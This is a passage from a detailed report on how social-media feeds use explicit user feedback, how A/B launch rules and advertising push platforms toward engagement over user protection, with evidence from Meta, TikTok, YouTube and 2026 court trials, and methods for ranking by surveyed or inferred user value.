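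This effect is much larger than the one Mozilla found on YouTube, but the two tests used the controls differently. The TikTok accounts were new, had one strong interest and rejected it every time it came up. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, on any subject, over as long as seven months. Mozilla also counted every later video that resembled a single rejected one. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that TikTok responds to users' feedback more than YouTube does.

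In the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic, for a total of fifteen runs with fresh accounts. The accounts that pressed "not interested" first watched each video on the topic, so the press had to outweigh a view that would normally count in the topic's favour. Pressing reduced the topic's presence in the feed significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

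### When the account starts watching again

Each run had two cloned accounts that skipped videos on the topic and two that pressed "not interested". For the final 200 videos, one account in each pair went back to watching the topic while its twin kept skipping or pressing "not interested". Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

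| Topic, five runs each | Returned after "not interested" | Returned after skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | 5 |
| Fitness | 2 | 4 |
| Sports betting | 1 | 2 |
| **Total of 15 runs** | **5** | **11** |

Pressing "not interested" kept the topic out of the feed better than skipping did, but in a third of the runs, implicit signals from later watching overrode that explicit signal and brought the topic back.

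The ten runs without a relapse are weaker evidence that TikTok honoured the "not interested" press. With only 200 videos per account and a strict 99 per cent confidence level, the test can miss large changes. If one twin received 10 videos on the topic, the other would need about 25 to count as a relapse, so the test would miss even a doubling. An account that had nearly cleared a topic from its feed also had few chances to watch it again. A real user could return to sports betting through a search or a friend's link, but the accounts used neither in this phase.

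Whether a relapse is a failure depends on the user. One person may have come to enjoy cooking videos, while another, like the user with two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, may be trying to stop gambling but still watch a betting clip late at night. TikTok receives the same data from both, so it would have to ask them or set a rule for how long a "not interested" instruction should last (see the section on design rules).

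The scripted accounts also behaved more simply than people do. They watched, skipped and pressed "not interested", but never liked a video or followed a creator, and they had no second interest to replace the first. Someone who started watching gardening videos instead of betting clips might change their feed faster, while someone who pressed the button once and forgot about it might barely change it. Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok at one point in time and don't claim that real users would see effects of the same size.

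A script also can't be used to judge whether a reduction is enough. A fall from 30.5 to 4.75 per cent is statistically clear, but a person recovering from an eating disorder could find one diet video in every twenty unbearable. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, users who complain that the button doesn't work may be right about their own experience even if an audit detects an effect.

### Telling the feed in words

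A "not interested" press doesn't record whether the user disliked the post's subject, creator or tone, so the model has to infer the reason. In 2025 and 2026 Meta added controls that accept written feedback. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the interests the app has inferred and lets users edit them. Facebook has a version with the same name, and may also ask people who press "not interested" what they disliked. Meta says its ranking combines this text with everything it already understands about what the user enjoys. The user's words therefore add to the behavioural record rather than replace it.

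Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a more temporary control on Threads, the company's text-based app. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the app adjusts the feed for three days. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that if a user engages with many of the resulting posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing such posts. He also said the three-day limit could change.

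A three-day request on Threads suits someone who wants basketball posts during the playoffs, but it is less suited to a lasting refusal. If someone asks for fewer posts about dieting and the request works, it produces no engagement for the main algorithm to learn from, and after three days the algorithm may return to its earlier predictions. The person also has to make the request in public. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how heavily it weighs requests against other signals.

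Meta's engineers have published a formula for one such combination. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system that turns users' feedback into a written profile of what they want more and less of. A language model compares each post with the profile and gives it an alignment score, a, which is negative for unwanted subjects. The system removes posts whose alignment falls below a threshold, τ, and ranks the others by

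s = αa + (1 − α)e

where e is predicted engagement and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the user's stated wishes count. Xu and colleagues do not give the values of α or τ.

Without the threshold, an unwanted video can still rank first. Suppose α is 0.3, and a user has asked for fewer diet videos and more gardening. A diet video with an alignment of −0.5 and a predicted engagement of 0.8 scores 0.41, while a gardening video with an alignment of 0.8 and a predicted engagement of 0.2 scores 0.38. With τ at −0.2, the system removes the diet video before ranking, however high its predicted engagement. But if the language model fails to detect the dieting theme and gives the video an alignment of −0.1, the video passes the threshold and ranks first with a score of 0.53.

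On 1,029 examples labelled by people, the model missed about a quarter of the posts that matched a user's profile, but it was still far better at identifying them than the platform's existing signals. The standard ranker already predicted how likely a user was to press "show less". If anything, that prediction was slightly higher for posts that matched the user's stated preferences (90th percentile 0.208) than for posts that did not (0.199). The comparison covers only the top of the range, and the posts that did not match may include some on subjects the user never mentioned. Even so, it suggests that predicting button presses is a poor substitute for recording what the user said.

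Xu and colleagues tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. Dislikes fell by 2.74 per cent and dismissals of posts by 1.70 per cent. These changes are modest, though the averages probably include many people who gave no feedback. Users could only give feedback by tapping short, ready-made reasons, so the experiment did not measure what happens when people write requests in their own words.

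### How Instagram serves a declared interest

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm". The whole team works at Meta, so the results are the company's own measurements.

A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "Painting". The system keeps only proposals supported by at least three events in the user's history, then shows the user a selection. When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of these interests, they rated about 88.5 per cent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 29 per cent reflected passing interests and 41 per cent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it. This second group made up roughly one in twenty of the interests shown, even after the system had filtered out the weakest guesses.

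Instagram users can add or suppress an interest. The app stores these edits separately from the model's inferences, and the edits take precedence until the user changes them. The record of what a user wants therefore lasts much longer than a request on Threads or a single press of "not interested" that becomes training data.

After a user adds an interest, the system works at several points in the pipeline:

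- It searches for matching videos by their wording, by their similarity to the interest and to videos the user has already responded to, and with a generative model. The results join the ordinary candidates.
- It temporarily raises the ranking scores of matching videos, because the user may not yet have watched enough of them for the ordinary model to predict much engagement.
- It can reserve a few of the top positions for matching videos, which guarantees them a place.
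- It counts how much the user has recently seen of each interest, holds back subjects that have appeared a lot and looks for more videos on those that have appeared little.

Guo and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that switched off the first three steps one after another to measure how much each contributed. They checked whether users received a video matching a newly declared interest on the day they declared it.

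| Step switched off, in order | Fall in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking scores | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 percentage points |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 percentage points |
| **All three** | **33.5 percentage points** |

The share of the effect attributed to each step depends on the order in which the researchers removed the steps. Still, the experiment shows that a bonus in the ranking score accounts for only part of the effect. If the system has not found any painting videos, a higher weight on painting can't put one in the feed.

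With everything switched on, users who went on to watch more than ten videos received a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6 per cent of the interests they had just declared. Some of those interests would have had a match anyway, since people often declare interests that their feeds already serve. Subtracting the 33.5 points suggests that about 46 per cent would have had a match without any help, but this estimate is rough because the two measures are defined slightly differently.

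Guo and colleagues do not give the average share of the feed that these interests take up, but they report that matching videos made up at least 5 per cent of recommendations for 82.6 per cent of eligible users with a declared interest. These matches include videos that the ordinary recommender found by itself, so the figure overstates how much users changed their feeds by declaring an interest. Of the videos counted as matches, a separate AI model classified 87.2 per cent as being on the right topic.

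Instagram already had a filter for suppressed interests. In another randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the filter and also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled a suppressed interest. Compared with the filter alone, this reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared by 11.8 per cent on the same day and 24 per cent after 28 days. The paper reports only these relative changes, not the shares themselves.

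These figures don't show how often a suppressed interest comes back. If half of them reappeared with the old filter, 38 per cent would still reappear after a 24 per cent reduction. If a tenth did, 7.6 per cent still would. Either way, some subjects return while the user's instruction to suppress them is still in force. For someone trying to avoid gambling or diet videos, the missing rate matters more than the 79.6 per cent for additions.

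### Whether watching still decides

Several of Instagram's measures of success do not depend on engagement. Same-day delivery measures whether a matching video arrived, and the AI judge checks whether it was on topic. But when Guo and colleagues tested a new way of finding more videos for older interests, their main measure was the share of interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds. The new method raised that share by 8.34 per cent.

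What users watch also helps determine which interests the system keeps finding videos for. Once an interest is no longer new, the system looks for more videos on it in advance only if it passes a "recent-view threshold". The paper doesn't define this threshold precisely. If it counts views of videos on that interest, a user could declare an interest in classical music, scroll past a few concerts when tired and gradually stop receiving them, even though "classical music" remained on their list of interests.

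Users liked 11.55 per cent of the recommended videos that matched their declared interests, compared with 9.90 per cent of the others. The ratio of positive to negative presses on content controls was also higher for the matching videos, at 6.44 against 2.95. But users skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. A ranker that mainly rewarded likes would therefore favour the matching videos, while one that mainly rewarded watch time would favour the others.

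These averages come from different sets of videos, not an experiment, so they don't show why people watched less. Users may approve of subjects that they find less gripping. The system may also choose less suitable videos for a new interest because it has little history to work with. Whatever the cause, Instagram feeds users' responses back into its ordinary recommender, which could learn from the shorter viewing times to predict less engagement with the subjects users had asked for.

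### Finding the controls and using them

Most of these controls take some effort to reach. TikTok puts "not interested" in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it. Kaplan and colleagues quote TikTok's advice that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". Facebook's "Your algorithm" is in the three-dot menu on each post. At the time of Mozilla's study, it took at least two clicks to reach YouTube's controls from a recommendation, and users had to open a separate tab to find a video and remove it from their watch history.

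Volunteers who had Mozilla's one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people pressed far more than everyone else. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. The button did not measurably reduce how many videos people watched.

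Most people don't use even a prominent button for rejecting videos. About five-sixths of the 22,722 volunteers in Mozilla's study of recommendations had such a button, and only 6,147, roughly a third of those who had it, ever used it to reject a video. The share is probably lower among ordinary users, who haven't volunteered for such a study.

Making feedback easier is also not enough. In one arm of their experiment, Xu and colleagues gave users the new tappable reasons but did not change the ranking to act on them. Clicks on the feedback options rose by 3.3 per cent, but dislikes and dismissals did not change significantly. They fell only when the system also removed and reordered posts according to what users had said. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely or never use the controls mostly get the ordinary ranking. Their feed still depends on what the platform infers from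 their behaviour.

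## How product decisions put engagement before user protection

When staff propose a change to a platform's ranking weights, buttons or default settings, they generally run an A/B test to compare it with the current version, and managers use the results to decide whether to launch it. Whether a change meant to protect users is launched therefore depends heavily on what the test measures and how long it runs.

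### How a change gets launched

The music-streaming company Spotify has published its rule for deciding whether to launch a product change after an A/B test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sorts the measurements in a test into four types.

| Type of metric | Condition for launching | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has improved | Minutes of music played |
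| Guardrail | None has fallen by more than a set margin | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None has significantly worsened | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | The experiment itself ran properly | Whether the two groups have the expected sizes |

The data must show that a change improves a success metric and that any loss on a guardrail metric is smaller than the most the company will tolerate. Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for significant declines. The rule produces a "shipping recommendation", but people make the decision.

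Whether a change passes depends largely on which measurements a company puts in each row. In this example, the first two rows contain minutes played, and only the crash rate represents the user's experience. For a protective change, such as demoting hostile posts, engagement would be a guardrail. If the margin is 0.2 per cent and the change reduces engagement by 0.4 per cent, it fails however much it protects users. A change that raises engagement passes even if it harms users in a way that no metric covers.

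Each added guardrail makes a harmless change more likely to fail at least one test. Suppose a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each guardrail test. With five independent guardrails, it has only a 33 per cent chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making each test more sensitive, which in this example would require nearly twice as many users. Teams therefore have a practical reason to use few guardrails, even if they care about what the omitted ones would protect.

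Users' feelings are especially hard to fit into such a rule. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cited. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, a platform would need survey answers from about 157,000 people in each group. Facebook staff wrote in 2020 that sentiment metrics were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A company that uses such a metric as a guardrail can therefore almost never show that a change is safe, and if it blocks only changes that cause statistically significant declines, it will block almost none.

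### How small losses add up

This process can favour engagement over users' welfare even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a platform tests 100 changes whose effects on engagement and on welfare are each normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent. The correlation between the two effects is −0.3. The platform launches the 50 or so changes that raise engagement. Together they raise engagement by about 4 per cent and lower welfare by about 1.2 per cent. Four in ten of the launched changes still make users better off, so a reviewer looking at them one at a time might not notice a pattern.

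If a post's quality and its predicted engagement were uncorrelated, welfare would stay the same on average. Many of the workshop's participants had found negative correlations between the two, though not everywhere. They said these were often large, and several thought they were stronger for posts about politics and health.

A guardrail metric can also decline through a series of small changes that each pass the test. Suppose a change lowers the metric by 0.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to +0.1 per cent. If the guardrail allows a decline of up to 0.5 per cent, the change passes, and the decline isn't statistically significant either because the interval includes zero. Twenty such changes would lower the metric by about 2 per cent.

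Launch tests can also miss slow effects, because they typically run for only one or two weeks. If a protective change lowers engagement by 0.5 per cent for three months and then raises it by 0.25 per cent, it makes up its losses after nine months, but a two-week test would record only the loss. Platforms do run longer comparisons, typically of 6 to 12 months, with a "holdout" group that doesn't receive new features. But these cover changes that the company has already launched, so a protective change that fails its two-week test may never get a longer one.

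### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

In November 2020, Facebook engineers and data scientists posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the company's internal network. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a summary of the results that the *New York Times* reviewed. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a model to predict users' answers and tested two ways of using it.

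| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the feed | Strongly demoted posts that users would probably call bad | Demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly |
| Objectionable posts | Became less visible | More of them stayed in the feed than in the first version |
| Number of times users opened Facebook ("sessions") | Fell | Did not fall |
| What happened next | The team tried a different approach | Facebook approved the change |

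The summary's explanation is that "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". This is unusually direct evidence, because the reason comes from the people who ran the test. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no decision-making authority. Neither point contradicts the summary, which is about sessions rather than time spent and doesn't describe sessions as the only consideration.

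Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell, so outsiders can't judge whether Facebook gave up a lot of protection to avoid a small loss. The survey question is also a limited measure of what users want, because someone may enjoy a post and still think it bad for the world. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation.

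Facebook also limited protective features for reasons other than engagement. Employees proposed notifying people who had interacted with false news, and built a model to demote "hate bait", posts that attract floods of hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions told the newspaper that policy executives blocked the notifications and restricted the model to groups because both would mainly affect right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, who oversaw the integrity division, denied this. He said that the notifications worked less well than hoped, and that demoting pages for hateful comments could punish publishers for what their followers wrote. He also denied that either project had stalled because it reduced use of Facebook.

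### The price of hiding toxic posts

An experiment outside the companies' control gives a cleaner test of whether protecting users reduces engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues had people install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic content from a randomly chosen group. *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), a ProMarket summary by one of the researchers, reports 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile.

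People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the three platforms, viewed less content and saw fewer advertisements. They also spent more time on other social media, and what they wrote became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content aroused people's curiosity and increased engagement. This fits the idea that people look at some posts without wanting more of them.

The experiment may not show what a platform would lose by making the change itself. An extension can only remove posts the platform has already chosen, while a platform could replace them with something the user likes. The fall in toxic writing could also make the site more pleasant for everyone else, which an experiment on 742 scattered users can't measure. Less time on the site also doesn't mean that the users were better off.

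Nextdoor, an app for neighbours, tested its own filters in two randomised trials with 200,000 users. One trial filtered comments after users had reported them. The other, in 2023 and 2024, used a model to score posts and comments as soon as people created them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that, overall, the filters changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved, as measured by participation in conversations, the writing of offensive content, and visits and general engagement. Filtering therefore doesn't always reduce engagement, though people may keep returning to a neighbourhood app for errands and local news whatever the filter removes.

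Switching off personalisation altogether is a blunter form of protection. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in which the platform TipTop gave some users randomly chosen posts instead of personalised ones for a month. Among active users of its Hindi content, time spent fell by 35 per cent, or about five minutes a day. Users shared 20 per cent fewer toxic posts. If both averages describe the same people, they shared about 23 per cent more toxic posts per minute online. Users would probably spend more time on a feed ranked by something better than engagement than on random posts, so the 35 per cent fall is closer to an upper limit on the usage lost to protection than an estimate of it.

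### When protection pays for itself

Facebook once gave a random group of users feeds ranked with fewer of the terms that demote low-quality posts. Removing the terms against clickbait and advertising-heavy sites had the largest effect. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. In an ordinary launch test, the quality terms would have appeared to reduce activity, even though they increased it in the long run.

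YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. Both examples come from Cunningham and colleagues, who collected public evidence on whether many quality measures improve long-term retention, as the workshop's participants commonly believed.

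A company might prefer to publicise the protective changes that benefited it, so these cases don't show how often such changes do. Longer tests can also favour engagement ranking. In a 2018 Facebook experiment with a mostly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3 per cent after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, a similar change lowered it by an average of 20 per cent over three months. A short test can therefore underestimate how much a ranking change harms or benefits users.

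Notifications offer a way to protect users' attention at little or no cost to the platform. Instagram had been choosing them with a model that predicted whether the user would click. But someone who is likely to click may have been about to open the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimates how much difference a notification makes:

incremental effect = P(user opens the app | notification) − P(user opens the app | no notification)

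Suppose one user has a 90 per cent chance of opening the app if sent a notification and an 88 per cent chance if not, while for another user the chances are 30 and 15 per cent. A model that selects for likely clicks would favour the first user, even though the notification adds only two percentage points. The new model would favour the second, for whom it adds 15. Meta says the change substantially reduced the number of notifications with no decline in engagement.

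Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that demotes notifications that repeat the same authors, content or product features. Meta says the system significantly reduced the daily number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the size of the reduction. The notifications removed mostly did little for engagement. Someone who wants fewer interruptions benefits from that, but the second user in the example would still receive the notification most effective at bringing them back.

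### Evidence from the 2026 trials

Lawsuits in 2026 put many of Meta's and YouTube's internal records before juries. In March, a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in a case brought by a young user. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August, and ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that Meta has settled with the states. Lawyers chose the records to win their cases, so the records are not a representative sample of either company's decisions.

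Meta and YouTube have both set targets for the time people spend on their platforms. Eastern Eye's *Zuckerberg denies targeting teens* describes emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by double-digit percentages. He testified that Meta once had such goals but has since changed its approach. YouTube set a goal of reaching a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, told the jury that YouTube was designed to give people the most value, not to maximise time. He said that a lot of scrolling would mean the recommendations weren't working.

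In a separate Tennessee trial, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company aims to increase teenagers' sessions rather than their time in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that time had been rising too. Counting sessions may be better than counting minutes, but Facebook's 2020 experiment shows that a target for sessions can also conflict with protecting users.

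The best-documented product decision from the Oakland trial concerns Take a Break, a reminder Instagram introduced in 2021 to help teenagers limit their use. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri had written in a blog post around the launch that more than 90 per cent of the feature's users kept it on. Both figures can be true, because if 20 in every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 18 keep it on, 90 per cent of those who tried it still use it, but they make up only 1.8 per cent of all teenagers. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure.

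Instagram made the reminders a default for teenagers in late 2024. Mosseri testified that he wished the company had fixed the low uptake sooner, but that by then it was "entirely moot". A lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had already sued in 2023. Mosseri also said there were "no silver bullets" and that Meta had introduced many other features. Other limits have also had little uptake. About 1 per cent of teenagers had set themselves a daily limit, according to *Zuckerberg prvič pričal glede obtožb Mete o zasvojenosti mladih*, a Slovenian report relaying the BBC's coverage of the Los Angeles trial.

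Meta had evidence of how much defaults matter. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document from 2021 about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 per cent of users hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. However, an internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2 per cent and had no effect on general well-being.

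Other records show that Facebook employees proposed a public audit in autumn 2018 of features that might "promote frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors", such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Duffy (2026), in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show*, reports that the employees considered inviting Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, but some worried that he might suggest changes the product teams wouldn't be willing to make. The audit never took place. A Meta spokesperson said that other research had informed the company's parental controls and default settings for teenagers, including one that pauses notifications overnight.

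Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* reports that earlier research at Facebook found teenagers describing their use in "an addict's narrative", wishing they could spend less time on Instagram but unable to stop. This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the user with two selves. A target for time or sessions would work against the teenagers' stated preference to use Instagram less.

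Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Oakland jury that the company consistently put profits before safety. He said that Meta earns nothing from people who put its product down (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Béjar knew the company from the inside, but his testimony about its motives is harder to weigh than a test result because it is his interpretation of its decisions. Meta rejects the accusation and said the trial would show its commitment to safety.

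In their opening case, the states accused Meta of hiding its research on teenagers. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that they quoted one document calling young users "the best ones" and another calling teenagers "hooked". These phrases show how some employees talked, but not why Meta launched or rejected a feature. Unlike the 2020 summary, none of the trial records described here links a measured loss of engagement to a particular decision.

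A careful review can also fail if reviewers don't see the relevant results. Bell (2026), in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, reports on testimony about Instagram employees who limited how much data on teenagers' safety Mosseri saw. Mosseri said he hadn't known they were doing this.

### Advertising and competition

Most feeds are free, and the platform earns money by placing advertisements among the posts. Its revenue is roughly

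users × minutes per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

If a protective change reduces the minutes users spend on the platform by 2 per cent and nothing else changes, revenue falls by 2 per cent. The platform could make up the difference by showing about 2 per cent more advertisements per minute, but this would make the feed worse for users. In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) treats the number of advertisements as the effective price that a platform sets for attention.

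Engagement ranking doesn't always increase advertising revenue. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal test in which users without the usual ranking scrolled for longer to find something interesting. They saw more advertisements, and revenue rose, but they also hid 50 per cent more posts. Facebook kept its ranking despite the extra revenue, so it was not simply maximising short-term advertising revenue. Techdirt suggests that the annoyance might eventually have driven users away, which is plausible given the 2018 experiment in which time spent kept falling.

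Advertisers can also push a platform towards protecting users. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms demote low-quality posts partly to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, and partly for ethical reasons. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue. That weakens the claim that Meta holds on to them for immediate profit, but they may be worth far more to the company once they are adults. According to an Instagram presentation shown in the Los Angeles trial, the company had to bring teenagers in even younger to "win big with teens".

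Competition makes it harder to accept even a temporary loss. At a 2025 antitrust trial, Mosseri described a worrying decline in engagement when he took over Instagram in 2018. The company estimated in 2019 that TikTok accounted for 23 per cent of the fall in the time Americans spent on the app. TechNode's *Instagram CEO 谈及与 TikTok 竞争* (2025) reports his view that a platform that isn't growing is slowly dying. A manager who believes that will be reluctant to wait nine months for the benefits of a protective change.

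The toxicity experiment suggests that this fear has some basis, since people whose feeds became less toxic spent more time on platforms where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides toxic posts may lose some users' time to rivals that don't. If every platform hid toxic posts, users would have fewer places to find them, and each platform would probably lose less of its users' time.

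## Ranking by what users say they value

To rank by something other than engagement, a platform must score every post for every user. People state what they value far less often than they click or watch, so each alternative to engagement depends on a way to estimate scores for a great many posts from a little direct evidence.

### Predicting survey answers

The most direct method starts with a question about a single post. Facebook has asked users whether a post was "worth your time", and Instagram has asked whether a reel was entertaining or funny. The platform puts the question to a small random sample of users, then trains a model on their answers, using facts about the post, the user and the user's behaviour. The model can then predict how any user would answer about any post, and the prediction becomes another term in the ranking score:

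S = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ + w_q q

Here q is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, and w_q is the weight the platform gives it.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that surveys are "far from pervasive" as ranking signals. The workshop may have attracted companies that were already interested in surveys.

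Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over clicks and buttons. A few heavy users produce most engagement, and people can press buttons strategically to influence what others see, but they can't choose when a random survey will appear. Survey results can still be biased, because people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them.

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they explained only 4 per cent of the variation. Such a weak model can still help a feed that selects from many candidates. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, the top 2 per cent of posts by prediction would get answers averaging 0.48 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect model, the average would be 2.42. Several platforms found that the same model was more accurate for some users and subjects than others,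 so platforms may need extra surveys where it is less accurate.

Skewed answers are another problem. Most people choose four or five on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Suppose 90 per cent of viewers say a passable video was worth their time and 93 per cent say the same of an excellent one. The model then has to learn the difference from a gap of only three percentage points. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between, so viewers who liked both videos can still rate them differently.

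The wording of the question also determines what the feed optimises. People give different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could try different wordings until it found an innocuous question that justified a controversial demotion. A ranking based on the answers would then partly reflect the company's preferences.

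In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. There is weaker evidence for the workshop's view that such surveys also improve retention, because only some of the platforms' survey models correlated with long-term retention.

### Inferring value from a rare button press

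Explicit objections are even rarer than likes. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Yet when it began factoring predicted dislikes into its ranking, based on signals such as clicks on the "X" in a post's corner, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use a rare, explicit signal to work out what more common behaviour reveals about value. They represent value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a post and 0 if not. The platform can't observe V, but it can observe ordinary behaviours B, such as clicks and replies, and the rare signal A, called an *anchor*, whose meaning is almost certain. It can then train its ranker to predict P(V = 1 | A, B), the probability that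 the user valued the post given these signals, instead of a weighted sum of behaviours.

For each combination of behaviours b, the law of total probability gives two equations, one for a = 1 (the user pressed the button) and one for a = 0 (the user didn't):

P(A = a, b) = P(A = a | b, V = 0) P(b, V = 0) + P(A = a | b, V = 1) P(b, V = 1)

The platform can count the frequencies on the left. If it also knows how often people press the button on posts they do and don't value, only P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1) remain unknown, and two equations are enough to find them. The method needs three assumptions:

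- Whatever else the user did, the chance of a press depends on whether they value the post.
- Pressing the button doesn't influence the other behaviours, usually because it is the last thing a user does with a post.
- Once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours that make a press more likely add no further information about value.

Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications recommending tweets, rather than to the main feed. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. To find out how value affects clicking, they compared notifications Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

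Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose users click on 14 per cent of the random notifications and 20 per cent of the chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued notifications is then 14 per cent, and for valued ones it must be 26 per cent to bring the average to 20. The probability that a user valued a notification they clicked on is

0.5 × 0.26 / 0.20 = 0.65

Suppose users also press "See less often" on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they click on. All of these presses come from the 35 per cent that users didn't value, so users press the button on 4 per cent of the unvalued notifications. If they press it on only 0.4 per cent of the clicked notifications they also reply to, then they didn't value a tenth of the notifications they replied to, and a reply raises the probability that they valued a notification to 0.9.

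The real estimates include these, where 0.5 is the probability of value before the user does anything:

| Behaviour | Model that ignores clicking before pressing | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watch a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Linger for more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Click on a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Linger for more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

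In the first model, most behaviours count as evidence that the user did *not* value the tweet, because people often open a notification to see what it is before pressing "See less often". In the invented example, suppose the press rate for all unvalued notifications, clicked or not, is 2 per cent. If a model compared the 1.4 per cent with this figure instead of with 4 per cent, the estimate would be that 70 per cent of clicked notifications were unwanted.

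The full model also learns from combinations of behaviors. Spending a long time on Twitter after opening a notification from the phone's home screen gives a probability of 0.906. The same amount of time after clicking a notification inside the app gives only 0.641, because the user was already in the app. A simple weighted sum would give the time the same credit in both cases. The estimates also rank a retweet above a reply as evidence of value, whereas Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the formula ranked the main feed.

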